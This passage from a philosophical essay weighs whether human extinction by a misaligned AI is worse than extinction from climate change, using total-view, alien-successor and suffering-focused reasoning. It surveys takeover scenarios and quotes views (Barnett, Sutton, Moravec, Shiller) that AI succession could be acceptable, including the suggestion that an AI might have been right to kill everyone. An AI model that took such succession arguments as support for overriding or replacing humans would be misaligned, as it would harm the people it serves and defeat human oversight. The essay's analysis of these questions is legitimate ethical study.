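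A better estimate would therefore include a chance that Earth never produces another intelligent species. If that chance is one half, with aliens as the fallback, the expected value after a climate extinction is half of 70 plus half of 10, or 40. The loss is then 60, which makes the AI extinction about 1.7 times as bad.

Harling also points out that a new intelligent species could succumb to the same dangers as we did. It might well build a rogue AI of its own. The calculation leaves out this risk for both species, since humans, too, get their 100 units only if nothing else kills them first. If both species had the same chance of surviving, we would scale both futures down by the same amount, and the ratio would stay about the same.

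A commenter on Evira's post reached a number similar to Nikola's by using Lukas Finnveden's estimates of how much of space other civilisations will claim. The commenter found that preventing an AI takeover would be about three times as good as preventing extinction by other means, assuming that alien futures are worth as much as human ones and that the AI's future is worth nothing. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because Nikola expects nearly all of the value left after human extinction to come from other Earth species, while the commenter gets all of it from aliens.

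### Why evolved aliens might share more of our values

Nikola gives little reason for thinking that aliens would do better than a misaligned AI. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, argued for this claim in more detail in 2022. He ranked four possible futures from best to worst: humans with the help of a friendly superintelligence, humans without it, a random alien species that had solved its own alignment problem, and a misaligned AI built by humans. He suspects that each step down loses a great deal of value.

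Soares grades possible futures on a seven-step scale. The top step, "Strong Utopia", realises at least 95% of what the future could be worth. "Weak Utopia" falls short of that but is still wonderful, and "Pretty Good" is at least as good as filling our part of space with the lives of fairly happy people from 2022. Two kinds of "Meh" come next, one with a lot of conscious experience and one with little or none. Only the two kinds of dystopia at the bottom are worse than empty space.

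He gives probabilities for these outcomes, which he describes as very rough and unstable. If humans somehow never build superintelligence and nobody conquers them, he puts the odds at about 14% for Strong Utopia and 68% for Weak Utopia. But he gives humans who never build superintelligence only a 20% chance of staying in control of their part of space. He puts 50% on an alien species overrunning them and 30% on a misaligned AI that aliens built. Across all three possibilities, his odds are about 3% for Strong Utopia, 15% for Weak Utopia, 21% for Pretty Good, 15% for the conscious kind of Meh, 42% for the unconscious kind and 3% for Weak Dystopia.

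If we count every misaligned AI as the unconscious kind of Meh, this mixture implies that he gives alien-run futures about a 45% chance of being Pretty Good or better, a 50% chance of being some kind of Meh and a 5% chance of being worse than nothing.

He expects far less from the AI. He thinks that by default it would kill everyone and fill space with copies of some tiny molecular structure that happened to satisfy its goals. He is about 90% confident that if hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs were made at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

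Soares expects more from aliens because they would have evolved much as we did. Evolution selects for leaving descendants over many generations, and creatures that do this well may come to care about things such as their young or their companions. Developers train AIs to be good at tasks that seem to require intelligence, and Soares thinks this is less likely to produce goals that overlap with ours. Aliens are also more likely than AIs to have lived in societies where they needed one another.

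He thinks human kindness owes a lot to luck. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families and weren't clever enough to calculate what they would gain from each favour, so a general concern for others worked well enough. They then developed civilisation too quickly for natural selection to reduce that concern. Some aliens may have had similar luck, but somebody would have to make an AI kind deliberately.

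This is a plausible reason for ranking aliens higher, but it rests on one example of an evolved civilisation, as Soares admits. Unlike aliens, modern AIs learn from a huge amount of human writing. That could bring their goals closer to ours than he expects, although an AI can learn what people value without valuing it. And the AI in this comparison has killed everyone, which suggests that it didn't acquire much human kindness.

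Shared values could also make things worse. Soares notes that a random alien world might be worse than a random AI-made one because aliens care about more of the same things as we do. A creature with no interest in pain has no particular reason to cause it, but one that understands pain might enjoy inflicting it. He guesses that the overlap in values helps more than it hurts, but he isn't sure.

If aliens would not come, Soares's ranking doesn't support the view that AI extinction is worse. He considers a universe full of tiny molecular structures about as good as an empty one, so it would make no difference which of the two followed our extinction. His figures also suggest discounting the value of outsiders taking our place. He gives an 80% chance to outsiders taking over, and 30 of those percentage points go to AIs that escaped their alien makers. So about three in eight of the outsiders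 who came for our part of space after a climate extinction might be rogue AIs, no better than the one we could have built.

Even if aliens would come, he thinks it would be a mistake to destroy ourselves and leave the universe to them, because he expects humans to do much better with it.

### If the heirs are worthless or cruel

Critics of the argument can accept that another species would replace us but deny that this would be good, because the species best placed to do so on a ruined Earth may not be one we would choose. One commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same* is fairly optimistic about mammals, which already have some emotional empathy and would probably have to become more cooperative to build a civilisation. But other animals might become intelligent and cooperative without developing empathy, and could be "selfish and Machiavellian". Chickens feel empathy for their own chicks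 but perhaps not for those of others, and the commenter doesn't know how far the empathy of crows, parrots or octopuses extends.

A commenter on Harling's post was less worried about this, arguing that a civilisation descended from cats would still love its young, even though they would be kittens rather than human children.

The argument still holds if a fair number of possible successors would be cruel, as long as successors would be worthwhile on average. Suppose later Earth life is equally likely to be as good as humans (1) or half as bad as humans are good (−0.5). The average is 0.25, so the expected future after climate extinction is worth about 25 units, a loss of 75. AI extinction is then still about a third worse than climate extinction. If the cruel case were as bad as the human case is good, the average would be zero and the difference would disappear.

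Some people think we should leave room for aliens even if we don't share their values. Another commenter on Evira's post gave a reason based on *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an idea from decision theory. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain many civilisations that reason much as we do. If we take care not to destroy what aliens could use, that is evidence that these civilisations take the same care, and some of the aliens they spare will have values like ours. These civilisations are too far away for us to influence, so the argument persuades only people who think a choice can be worth making because it is evidence of something good, even if it doesn't cause it. The argument is also a reason to work harder to prevent extinction by AI, and doesn't show that the outcome itself is worse.

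### If the AI does not spread

The fourth step assumes that the AI leaves Earth and keeps everyone else out. Nikola puts the chance that an AI catastrophe would go beyond killing humans close to 1. A commenter on Evira's post accepted that a single superintelligent agent expanding into space would be a serious obstacle to aliens, but doubted that we can be more than 90% confident of any detail of the world after an AI catastrophe. We haven't built the technology that would cause it, and a disaster involving many weaker systems might not produce anything that could take over a galaxy. Even an AI that expanded might meet a more powerful alien civilisation, or trade with one.

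Another commenter, on *Not all x-risk is the same*, thinks an AI might treat aliens quite differently from how it treated us. That commenter considers an AI catastrophe less bad than the end of all life on Earth from other disasters, even if the AI spreads.

Suppose the AI spreads through space in half of AI extinctions, for a loss of 100, and kills only humans in the other half, for a loss of 30. The average loss is then 65, a little over twice the loss of 30 from a climate extinction that spares other species. If the AI spreads in only one case in ten, the average falls to 37, about 1.2 times the climate loss.

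So even a small chance that the AI spreads makes AI extinction worse on average, as long as our successors would have been worth having. But not every AI extinction would be worse. An AI might kill everyone with a pathogen that infects only people, then break down within a year because it can't replace its own chips. Any species that later took our place would still have the forests, a mild climate and the reachable universe, and chimpanzees would still be alive. A climate collapse that killed the last human would leave future species a far more damaged planet, so on this argument it would be worse than that AI extinction.

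## The view that extinction by AI is less bad because the AIs would carry on

The argument that extinction by AI is worse assumes that the rogue AI would do nothing worthwhile with the universe. If it instead built a worthwhile civilisation, extinction by AI would leave something valuable behind, whereas extinction from climate change might leave nothing. Someone can hold this view without welcoming extinction by AI.

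### An asteroid and an AI takeover

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended this view at length in 2024 and 2025. He compares an AI takeover with a giant asteroid that destroys all complex life on Earth, after which no civilisation ever follows ours. An AI takeover might also kill every human, but the AIs would survive and could build a civilisation across many galaxies.

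On the total view, the well-being of those AIs would count as much as ours. If they lived lives as good as our descendants would have had, and in similar numbers, they would make up for nearly all the loss from our extinction. They would not make up for the deaths of everyone alive, but Broome conservatively put the number of missing future people at tens of trillions. If a missing life counts as much as a death, the eight billion deaths are less than a thousandth of the total loss.

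Barnett still calls the deaths a disaster, and he does not want an AI to replace him or anyone else. He denies only that the disaster would be as large as losing the whole future. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he gives two reasons for thinking that unaligned AIs would matter about as much as humans. Physicalist theories of consciousness suggest that they would be conscious, and developers train them on human writing, so they would probably pick up many of our ideas about what is valuable. *A reflection on the posts I have written* adds that it is arbitrary to count a mind for less because it runs on silicon rather than carbon.

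Barnett also compares replacement by AI with the ordinary turnover of generations. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years, and people with different values will run the world. He doubts that handing over to AIs would be far worse. I think most people would first object that in ordinary turnover people mostly get to live out their lives. Barnett counts the years people would lose as part of what makes the deaths terrible, but his comparison is about what comes afterwards.

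Whether the AIs' future has value makes a large difference to whether AI development should be paused. Barnett supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause. If advanced AI could have saved them all from the first year, an assumption very generous to Barnett's side, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the population, while removing a 1% chance that everyone dies. Counting only people alive today, the pause does more harm than good. But if extinction by AI also prevents tens of trillions of future lives, and the AIs' future has no value to offset that loss, removing the 1% chance saves at least a hundred billion lives in expectation, and the pause is easily justified.

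### Whether climate extinction belongs with the asteroid

Like Barnett's asteroid, extinction from climate change would leave no civilisation on Earth. But the asteroid would also kill every animal from which a new civilisation might evolve, and climate change probably wouldn't.

Barnett says that past mass extinctions never ended complex life, and he thinks replacement by AI would be a similar transition. The comparison applies at least as well to human extinction from climate change.

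The two extinctions differ mainly in how soon a successor appears and how certain one is. The AI would already be there, with working factories and all of human science, whereas a successor after climate extinction might be half a billion years away, on the estimate in Nikola's calculation, or might never come. Climate extinction is therefore comparable to the asteroid case only if no successor ever appears. Barnett's contrast also fails if the AI doesn't last.

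### When replacement does not count as extinction

On some definitions, extinction by AI might not count as human extinction. Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risk its standard definition, uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. On either definition, humanity could survive in machines even if everyone now alive died and left no biological descendants.

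Some AIs could meet one definition but not the other. An intelligent system with no experiences would count as intelligent life in Bostrom's sense, if we are willing to call it life, but it would probably lack the moral status that Greaves and MacAskill require. A conscious AI could meet both definitions and still be cruel. Bostrom addresses bad successors separately, because he also counts the destruction of our potential for *desirable* development as an existential catastrophe. If AIs replaced us and filled the galaxy with paperclips, that would be an existential catastrophe even if it wasn't extinction.

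Torres objects to this way of talking and distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Most people take "human extinction" to mean our species dying out. Someone who uses the broad definition can sincerely campaign against human extinction and still be content for every member of our species to disappear this century, as long as the right machines take over. Torres considers that attitude a kind of pro-extinctionism.

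Torres is right that the broad definition misleads people, and it doesn't settle any question about value either. Whether or not we call the AI human, it would have killed eight billion people, and we would still have to ask how good its future would be.

### Christiano's good successors

Christiano tried to quantify this in 2018. He pointed out that a future in which AIs spread through the universe and get what they want could be good for two reasons. The AIs might be aligned, meaning that they want what we want. Or they might want something else, and we might still be glad that they flourish.

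He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to be worth at least 90. That is a very high bar for something that doesn't share our preferences.

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors to us. His example is deliberately impractical. Suppose we simulated the Earth on a computer, reran evolution until a civilisation appeared, and handed it control just before it became as advanced as ours. Its members would be aliens to us, but they would have come about much as we did, and it is hard to see why slightly different planets or a smaller population would make their lives worth less. He also finds the golden rule compelling. If we would want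 another civilisation to give creatures like us a chance when its only alternative was a serious risk of extinction, we have some reason to do the same.

Christiano complains that people who sympathise with any AI descendants are thinking of children, when they could just as well be thinking of companies. For example, an automated PepsiCo might fill the universe while pursuing its strange version of maximising profit. He also separates two questions that sympathetic people confuse, whether an AI can suffer and whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted. The ability to suffer is enough to make cruelty to the AI wrong, but the long-run future depends mostly on the second question.

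He says that, if forced to guess, he thinks the possibility that unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms recovers 25% of the expected value we lose by building them. He adds that more thought could move this estimate to 0% or above 90%. With a range that wide, he is close to saying he doesn't know, but we can still use the 25% figure to work out what would follow from it.

The aligned future is again worth 100 and an empty universe 0. If the AIs' future is worth 25, extinction by AI loses 75, while climate extinction with no successor loses 100, which is a third worse. If another species may follow us, the comparison depends on how likely that is. Using Nikola's values, a new species on Earth would be worth about 70, and aliens would be worth about 10 if no such species evolved. If *p* is the chance of a new species, the future after climate extinction is worth 70*p* + 10(1 − *p*). The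 two extinctions are equally bad when this equals 25, which happens when *p* is 25%.

| Value of the AI's future | Loss from AI extinction | Climate loss divided by AI loss, if nobody follows us | Chance of a new species above which AI extinction is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | AI extinction worse at any chance |
| 10 | 90 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 25 | 75 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 50 | 2.0 | 67% |
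| 90 | 10 | 10 | AI extinction never worse |

If Christiano's guess is right, climate extinction is worse than AI extinction if Earth has less than a one in four chance of producing another intelligent species, and AI extinction is worse otherwise. The figures don't include the deaths of people alive today, which happen in both cases.

One commenter under Christiano's post went further, arguing that even a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a bad AI outcome, isn't so bad, since human civilisation would at least have left a permanent mark. Christiano replied that he would "also agree that paperclipping is better than extinction". He gave no reason or figure and was clearing up a misunderstanding, so the remark deserves little weight. Still, it comes from a prominent safety researcher who thinks aligning AI is by far the most likely way to a good outcome.

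A commenter elsewhere made a similar but more careful distinction. They think a universe controlled by a misaligned AI is considerably better than one whose distant galaxies nobody ever uses, but probably somewhat worse than one that no civilisation from Earth ever settles, because aliens might settle it instead.

### Replacing ourselves on purpose

A few writers go beyond ranking the two disasters and welcome replacement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the best known of them for many years. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) starts from the idea that humans inherit both DNA and culture, and that culture, which passes from mind to mind through language, books and lately machines, already contains far more information than DNA. Intelligent robots would let culture exist without our bodies, so Moravec called them "the children of our minds". In that paper, humans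 keep the Earth as a kind of nature reserve while the machines expand into space.

By 1995 Moravec no longer expected us to keep the Earth for long. Platt reported in *Superhumanism*, an article for *Wired*, that Moravec thought machines in space would outstrip the ones on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. The takeover "will be swift and painless". Moravec refused to call this our demise. He said that a new generation of children doesn't mean the extinction of the adults before them, and that the robots would be a continuation of us in the same way.

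Of the visions of replacement, this one is closest to extinction by AI. It is optimistic because it assumes that machines which began with our programming will keep many of our priorities, however far they develop. A misaligned AI has already departed from its makers' priorities, so Moravec's comparison with children is weakest when applied to extinction by rogue AI.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards, made a newer version of the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that succession is inevitable because nobody runs the world on behalf of all humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. Even if all of this is true, the result could still be dreadful, and Sutton accepts that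 succession could turn out well or badly.

Sutton welcomes it for a different reason. He sees four stages of the universe, in which dust gives rise to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings that can design others. In *The future of AI*, he says we should embrace this last step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also thinks we can choose whether to regard the AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and feel horrified.

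Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing over power to a coming generation of them. Sutton answered that humanity's record is pretty bad, so he is open to change. That record is a fair reason not to set the value of a human future too high, but it is little evidence of how good the AIs' future would be. And if we can choose to see the AIs as our children, the fact that we see them that way isn't evidence that their lives go well.

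The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful defence of this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He starts from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't improve our own lives if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who those future people are. For example, it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for profit, even if the people who will suffer would not otherwise have existed. He then argues that we can't plausibly accept this principle and reject its positive counterpart, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would have to sacrifice comparatively little.

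Suppose we can make artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including love, joy and a taste for mathematics, and can leave out ageing, cruelty and prejudice. The food, land and energy that support one human might support many such minds, each with a better life. Shiller concludes that the decent thing would be to let our species die out and leave the Earth's resources to them.

Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make a life better. He replies that if so, we could give our successors just the right amount, since it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had it. Another objection is that we could improve ourselves instead. Shiller answers that it is probably easier to start from scratch than to repair a body that wasn't designed for repairs. Someone might also value humans as part of the world's diversity, as we value gorillas and blue whales. He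 replies that artificial minds could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve the species.

He also allows that we might read the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose conclusion is so hard to accept that it casts doubt on the assumptions. A sceptic can deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made them. Those replies leave the moral question open, because we may learn more about minds. The remaining ways to resist the conclusion are to find something valuable in us that nobody could replace, or to say that we owe future generations very little.

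These arguments don't easily apply to a rogue AI. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and wants humans to dwindle comfortably over generations, alongside their successors. Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary. Shiller also assumes that we choose what our successors are like, which we fail to do when we build a misaligned AI. These writers make a decent case that a future without humans *could* be better than one with them, but they give little reason to expect a better future from an AI that killed everyone.

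Another reason to want AIs to carry on doesn't depend on the total view. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings with human-like lives could make our own lives more meaningful by carrying on after us, much as Scheffler thought future people do. By the same reasoning, an AI that finished our physics might complete part of what Knutzen calls our unfinished business. Whether the dead runners in Knutzen's relay race share in the win depends on whether the AI is on their team, which is hard to believe if the AI killed them.

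### Human values as a narrow target

Critics of Barnett usually start from the idea that human values are complicated and easy to get wrong. We care about friendship, beauty, learning, freedom, fairness and much else, and a future that got most of these slightly wrong might contain little that we would recognise as good. Soares ranks misaligned AI low for this reason. Another version of the argument, from one of Barnett's critics, is that nobody can write down a full list of what humans value, so the only pointer to those values is humans themselves, and AIs won't share that pointer.

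Barnett asks whose values these are, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the standard arguments to see whether they still sound impartial. He says the values of people alive today will disappear when they die, whatever happens with AI, and he doesn't see why it should matter so much that the world's next owners are human. The critic answers that we share genes and a culture with our grandchildren, so their values will be much closer to ours than an AI's will be. Barnett thinks this may not be true of the AIs people actually build, because human data will shape them too.

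He also answers, more convincingly I think, that an odd goal can still make for a good life. A man who badly wants a luxury wristwatch doesn't want anything noble, but getting it is good for him. A civilisation of conscious beings who loved making paperclips could be full of satisfaction, which is what counts on the total view, even though the paperclips are worthless.

Christiano doubts that this would produce much value. Suppose an AI wants to make some kind of object, and the objects happen to be conscious and enjoy themselves. That universe would contain some good experience, but far less than it could, because nobody would be aiming for it. Barnett replies that humans don't aim for it either. Few people are total utilitarians. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, and many would preserve wilderness even if a data centre full of happy minds could replace it. He thinks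 a human future would therefore contain only a small part of the well-being it could.

If Barnett is right about this, his argument lowers our estimate of the human future more than it raises our estimate of the AI's future. That matters when we compare those two futures. But to compare extinction by AI with extinction from climate change, we have to compare the AI's future with whatever follows a climate collapse, and some good experience is better than none, even if nobody aimed for it.

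### Not knowing either way

Another critic said that Barnett had no evidence for the very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours, and that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling everyone else speciesist. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should therefore suspend judgment until somebody has evidence.

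But not knowing whether AIs would be worth more or less than us doesn't make the two equal in expectation. If AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious, and would live as well as humans if they were, their future is worth 70% as much as ours in expectation. To make up the difference, conscious AIs would have to be worth about 1.4 times as much as we are. Barnett thinks they might be, since they could be more richly conscious than we are or care more about creating happy lives. That is possible, but it is a further guess, and the two futures are equal only if the extra value is about that large. We also know from experience that human lives are often worth living, and we have no such evidence about AIs.

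The critic's point is a serious problem for Barnett's case against pausing AI, which depends on an AI future being worth nearly as much as a human one. If it is worth 70% as much, human extinction by AI would still lose 30% of the value of a future with tens of trillions of lives, which is equivalent to losing trillions of lives.

Even if Barnett's opponents win that argument, extinction by AI would still be less bad than extinction from climate change if nothing followed the climate extinction and the AI's future were worth just 5% of a human one. A critic who accepts the total view can deny this only by claiming that the AI's future would have no value or negative value, or that someone else would have made better use of the same stars.

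### Whether preferring humans is a bias

Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) opens with an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Barnett makes the same charge more philosophically. Following Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, he holds that sentience or preferences matter morally and that species doesn't. He thinks an impartial person has no reason to mourn the species in addition to its members.

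Alexander asks what the digital life would be like. It might not be conscious, it might be one enormous mind rather than many individuals, and it might have no interest in art. Someone who values consciousness, individuality and art has a reason to prefer humans beyond the fact that they are human, and would drop the preference if the AIs had these things too. A commenter on the essay objected that only the total amount of joy matters, and recalled once suggesting that we might have a duty to fill the universe with machines that sat around being happy. People who find that future empty probably value more than joy, and calling them speciesist doesn't show that they are mistaken.

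Others accept the preference without giving a further reason. One critic told Barnett that everybody draws a line somewhere, since utilitarians exclude rocks and plants, and that drawing it around human concerns is no more arbitrary. But excluding a conscious AI is more arbitrary than excluding a rock, because the AI would have a point of view from which things could go well or badly. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel offers a principled version in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, treating it as a moral axiom that the future should stay recognisably human. He argues that as civilisation becomes less human, we lose the ability to judge it at all. For example, we can't say what murder would mean to a being that can make endless copies of itself.

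Barnett also appeals to ordinary opinion, using two scenarios. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the second, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. Barnett expects most people to choose the first, and I think he is right. But the scenarios differ greatly in how well living people fare, so the choice is weak evidence of how much the species matters. A fairer test would hold the deaths fixed and change only who comes next: other humans, happy aliens or nobody. I suspect most people would rank them in that order, which would suggest that they both care about the species and think some successor is better than none.

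A preference for humans doesn't help much in deciding whether extinction from climate change or from AI is worse, since both would destroy whatever is special about humans. If Hoel is right that we can't judge an inhuman future, we should perhaps leave the AI's civilisation out of the comparison, and then the two extinctions are about equal in this respect. Extinction by AI is worse only if we think the AI's future would be worse than nothing, or that it would take the place of something better.

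### What the killing says about the killer

Christiano's 25% is an average over unaligned AIs, many of which might leave us alive, perhaps with part of the Earth to ourselves. Extinction by AI involves only the ones that kill everyone, and we should expect those to be worse than average.

An example with invented figures shows how much worse. Suppose a quarter of unaligned AIs would create a future as good as an aligned AI would, worth 100, and the rest would create one worth nothing, so the average is 25. Suppose also that a tenth of the first group would kill everyone, compared with half of the second. Out of 1,000 unaligned AIs, 25 from the first group and 375 from the second would then kill everyone. Only one in sixteen of the AIs that kill everyone would create a good future, so the average value of the future after an AI extinction is about 6 rather than 25. That is less than the 10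 Nikola gives to aliens, so on Nikola's figures extinction from AI would once again be worse than extinction from climate change, even if no new species ever evolved on Earth.

How far the average falls depends on how reluctant a good successor would be to kill. *Being nicer than Clippy* points out that an AI killing everyone is a separate problem from what it then does with the galaxies, and that utilitarianism, taken literally, could also recommend killing everyone. An AI that wanted as much well-being as possible might kill us because the matter in our bodies and cities could support happier beings, and someone who holds the total view could hardly call that AI's values worthless. If good and worthless AIs were equally likely to kill everyone, the killing would be no evidence of which kind we had built, and the average would stay at 25.

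Anyone who relies on this view has to accept that the AI might have been right to kill us, and that people might have been right to kill humanity themselves if they could have built the same future. Shiller, who would like AIs to replace us, doesn't endorse either conclusion.

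## How the comparison looks if suffering or wild nature counts most

Most of the arguments so far have been about the flourishing of humans or whoever comes after us. Suffering-focused ethics instead puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, and ecocentric ethics values species and ecosystems for their own sake. Under both views, the comparison depends heavily on what happens to the rest of life on Earth.

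### Wild animals after the last human

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several views within suffering-focused ethics. On one, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. On another, happiness is only the absence of suffering, so creating a happy person adds nothing of value.

The suffering-centred view favoured the fast extinction over the slow one in the earlier example because fewer people lived through hunger and fear, but that example counted only people. *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a high estimate of about 10<sup>18</sup> sentient animals alive at any time, excluding mites and nematodes. Its author expects the Earth to stay habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years.

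If that many animals live on for 500 million years, they will live a total of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> years. The people in the slow extinction live about 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> years, so there are roughly 400 trillion animal years for each human one. Even if an average year of an animal's life contains a billionth of the suffering in a year of human decline, the animals would suffer about 400,000 times as much in total. For anyone who thinks insects can suffer even slightly, then, how people die barely affects the result.

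The usual argument that wild animals suffer a lot is that most of them die very young. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to breed. The rest starve or get eaten, mostly as larvae, and nobody knows whether larvae feel anything.

The strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on wild animal welfare, does not assume that wild animals' lives are bad on balance. In the discussion of *Transformative AI and wild animals*, the director would not press a button that instantly wiped them all out. According to the essay, we know "basically nothing" about how the most numerous animals fare. Even signs of stress are hard to interpret, because stress can rise with pleasure as well as displeasure.

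This uncertainty matters most to people who weigh good experiences against bad ones. On the total view, the end of all wild animals would be a gain if their lives are bad on balance and a loss if they are good. Someone who thinks that happiness never makes up for severe suffering would count it as a gain in either case, as long as some animals suffer severely, which is hard to doubt.

Both extinctions would also end factory farming, but extinction by AI would probably end it sooner. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. If people kept up that rate through fifty years of climate collapse, they would slaughter another 3.4 trillion. Farmed animals may suffer more intensely than most wild animals, but there are far fewer of them.

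So human extinction from climate change would leave nearly all of the world's animal suffering in place. A later intelligent species might add to it by starting to farm animals again. An AI that covered the planet with machinery would end that suffering, provided it created none of its own.

### Whether the AI would create suffering of its own

Sotala and Gloor think a rogue AI might cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. The risk of such suffering is called a suffering risk, or *s-risk*, and one they describe comes from an AI that doesn't care about suffering at all.

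Their argument starts with pain, which is useful because it makes animals avoid damage. Pain seems to be present in at least all vertebrates, so it may be the simplest way to get that behaviour. A superintelligence would need many smaller agents to work for it, such as robots or programs that solve part of a problem. If agents that feel pain did the job most efficiently, the superintelligence would build them. Humans might hesitate because we evolved empathy for those we live among, but a system with no rivals or companions would not have needed it. The superintelligence could therefore create enormous numbers of suffering workers without wanting them to suffer.

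Those workers might have few pleasures to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive ones encourage play and exploration. Over time, play and exploration build skills and friendships. An AI trying to stay in control might not benefit from workers who built up their own resources, so it could give them the equivalent of fear but not of joy.

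What evolution found may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence would choose. Evolution can only modify existing animals, whereas an engineer can start again with a better design. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would move from good states towards better ones and never need to suffer. They also discuss the argument that people are mostly lazy rather than evil, so cruelty disappears once there is a more efficient alternative, as when machines reduced the demand for forced labour. An indifferent AI would drop pain for the same reason, but only if painless workers were at least as efficient.

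A rogue AI could also cause suffering by running simulations. For example, to estimate whether it would meet other civilisations, it might simulate the evolution of life on Earth in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. Wild-animal suffering would then resume in simulation, even though the AI had ended it in the real world.

An AI could also cause suffering for reasons other than indifference. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental suffering, a side effect of pursuing some large goal, from suffering that an agent inflicts on purpose. Sotala and Gloor's example of the second kind is an AI that creates suffering minds to blackmail an opponent who cares about them. They also think an AI that gets human values *nearly* right could produce more suffering than one with entirely different goals. It might care about minds like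 ours, and so create many of them, but give too little weight to their pain. An AI with values closer to ours would therefore not necessarily be a better successor.

Even an AI that accepted the total view might use suffering workers. Sotala and Gloor cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. If building painless robots took an extra week, such an AI might decide that the delay would lose too many lives.

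### What the argument assumes about consciousness

None of this would happen if the AI's workers felt nothing. Sotala and Gloor call the requirements for consciousness and suffering a major open question. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create suffering by accident. Suffering would be rarer if it requires a particular kind of self-model.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has since proposed stricter requirements for suffering, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises. On his account, a system suffers only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that feel bad to it, and can't distance itself from those states by recognising them as mere representations. People designing a system could therefore prevent suffering by leaving out any one of these, but an AI indifferent to suffering would leave one out only if doing so was useful.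 Metzinger wants a moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, according to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026).

Others are more worried about the near future. Dung (2025), in *Saving Artificial Minds*, argues that developers could well soon build AI that can suffer. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes the concern that digital minds might have neutral or negative experiences by default if their makers optimise for performance instead of welfare. A rogue AI that made digital minds would be an extreme case of such a maker.

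The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the assumption that computation alone can produce experience. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, he thinks consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms. If he is right, robots and simulations would feel nothing, and the AI could create suffering only by making something close to living tissue.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that systems based on language models lack the bodily vulnerability needed for suffering. He argues that they also have no drive to preserve themselves, dominate or compete for resources. But in extinction scenarios, those drives are usually why the AI kills everyone. An AI that killed everyone would therefore be unlike the systems Heylighen describes, so his argument is weaker evidence about whether it or its workers could suffer.

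### Why the verdict can go either way

The ranking below counts only the suffering that comes after the last human death.

| What happens | Suffering afterwards | Rank (1 = least bad) |
|---|---|---|
| AI sterilises the Earth and creates no minds | None on Earth | 1 |
| Climate collapse kills most animals too | Less at first, then probably about as much as before | 2 |
| Climate collapse spares most animals | Continues for hundreds of millions of years | 3 |
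| AI creates vast numbers of suffering minds | Possibly far more than there has ever been on Earth | 4 |

The two climate cases differ less than they seem to. If a collapse halved the number of animals for ten million years before they recovered, it would remove the equivalent of five million years of animal life, or 1% of the suffering over 500 million years. A damaged planet might also favour small animals that have many young and lose most of them, so it could have fewer species but just as much suffering.

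The two AI cases involve the least and the most suffering, and the gap between them is enormous. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that one star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, ten million times the number of animals in the estimate above. Suppose an AI creates either no minds or that many, each suffering as much and for as long as a typical wild animal. The expected suffering after an AI extinction would then be lower than after a climate extinction only if the chance of the AI creating those minds was below one in ten million.

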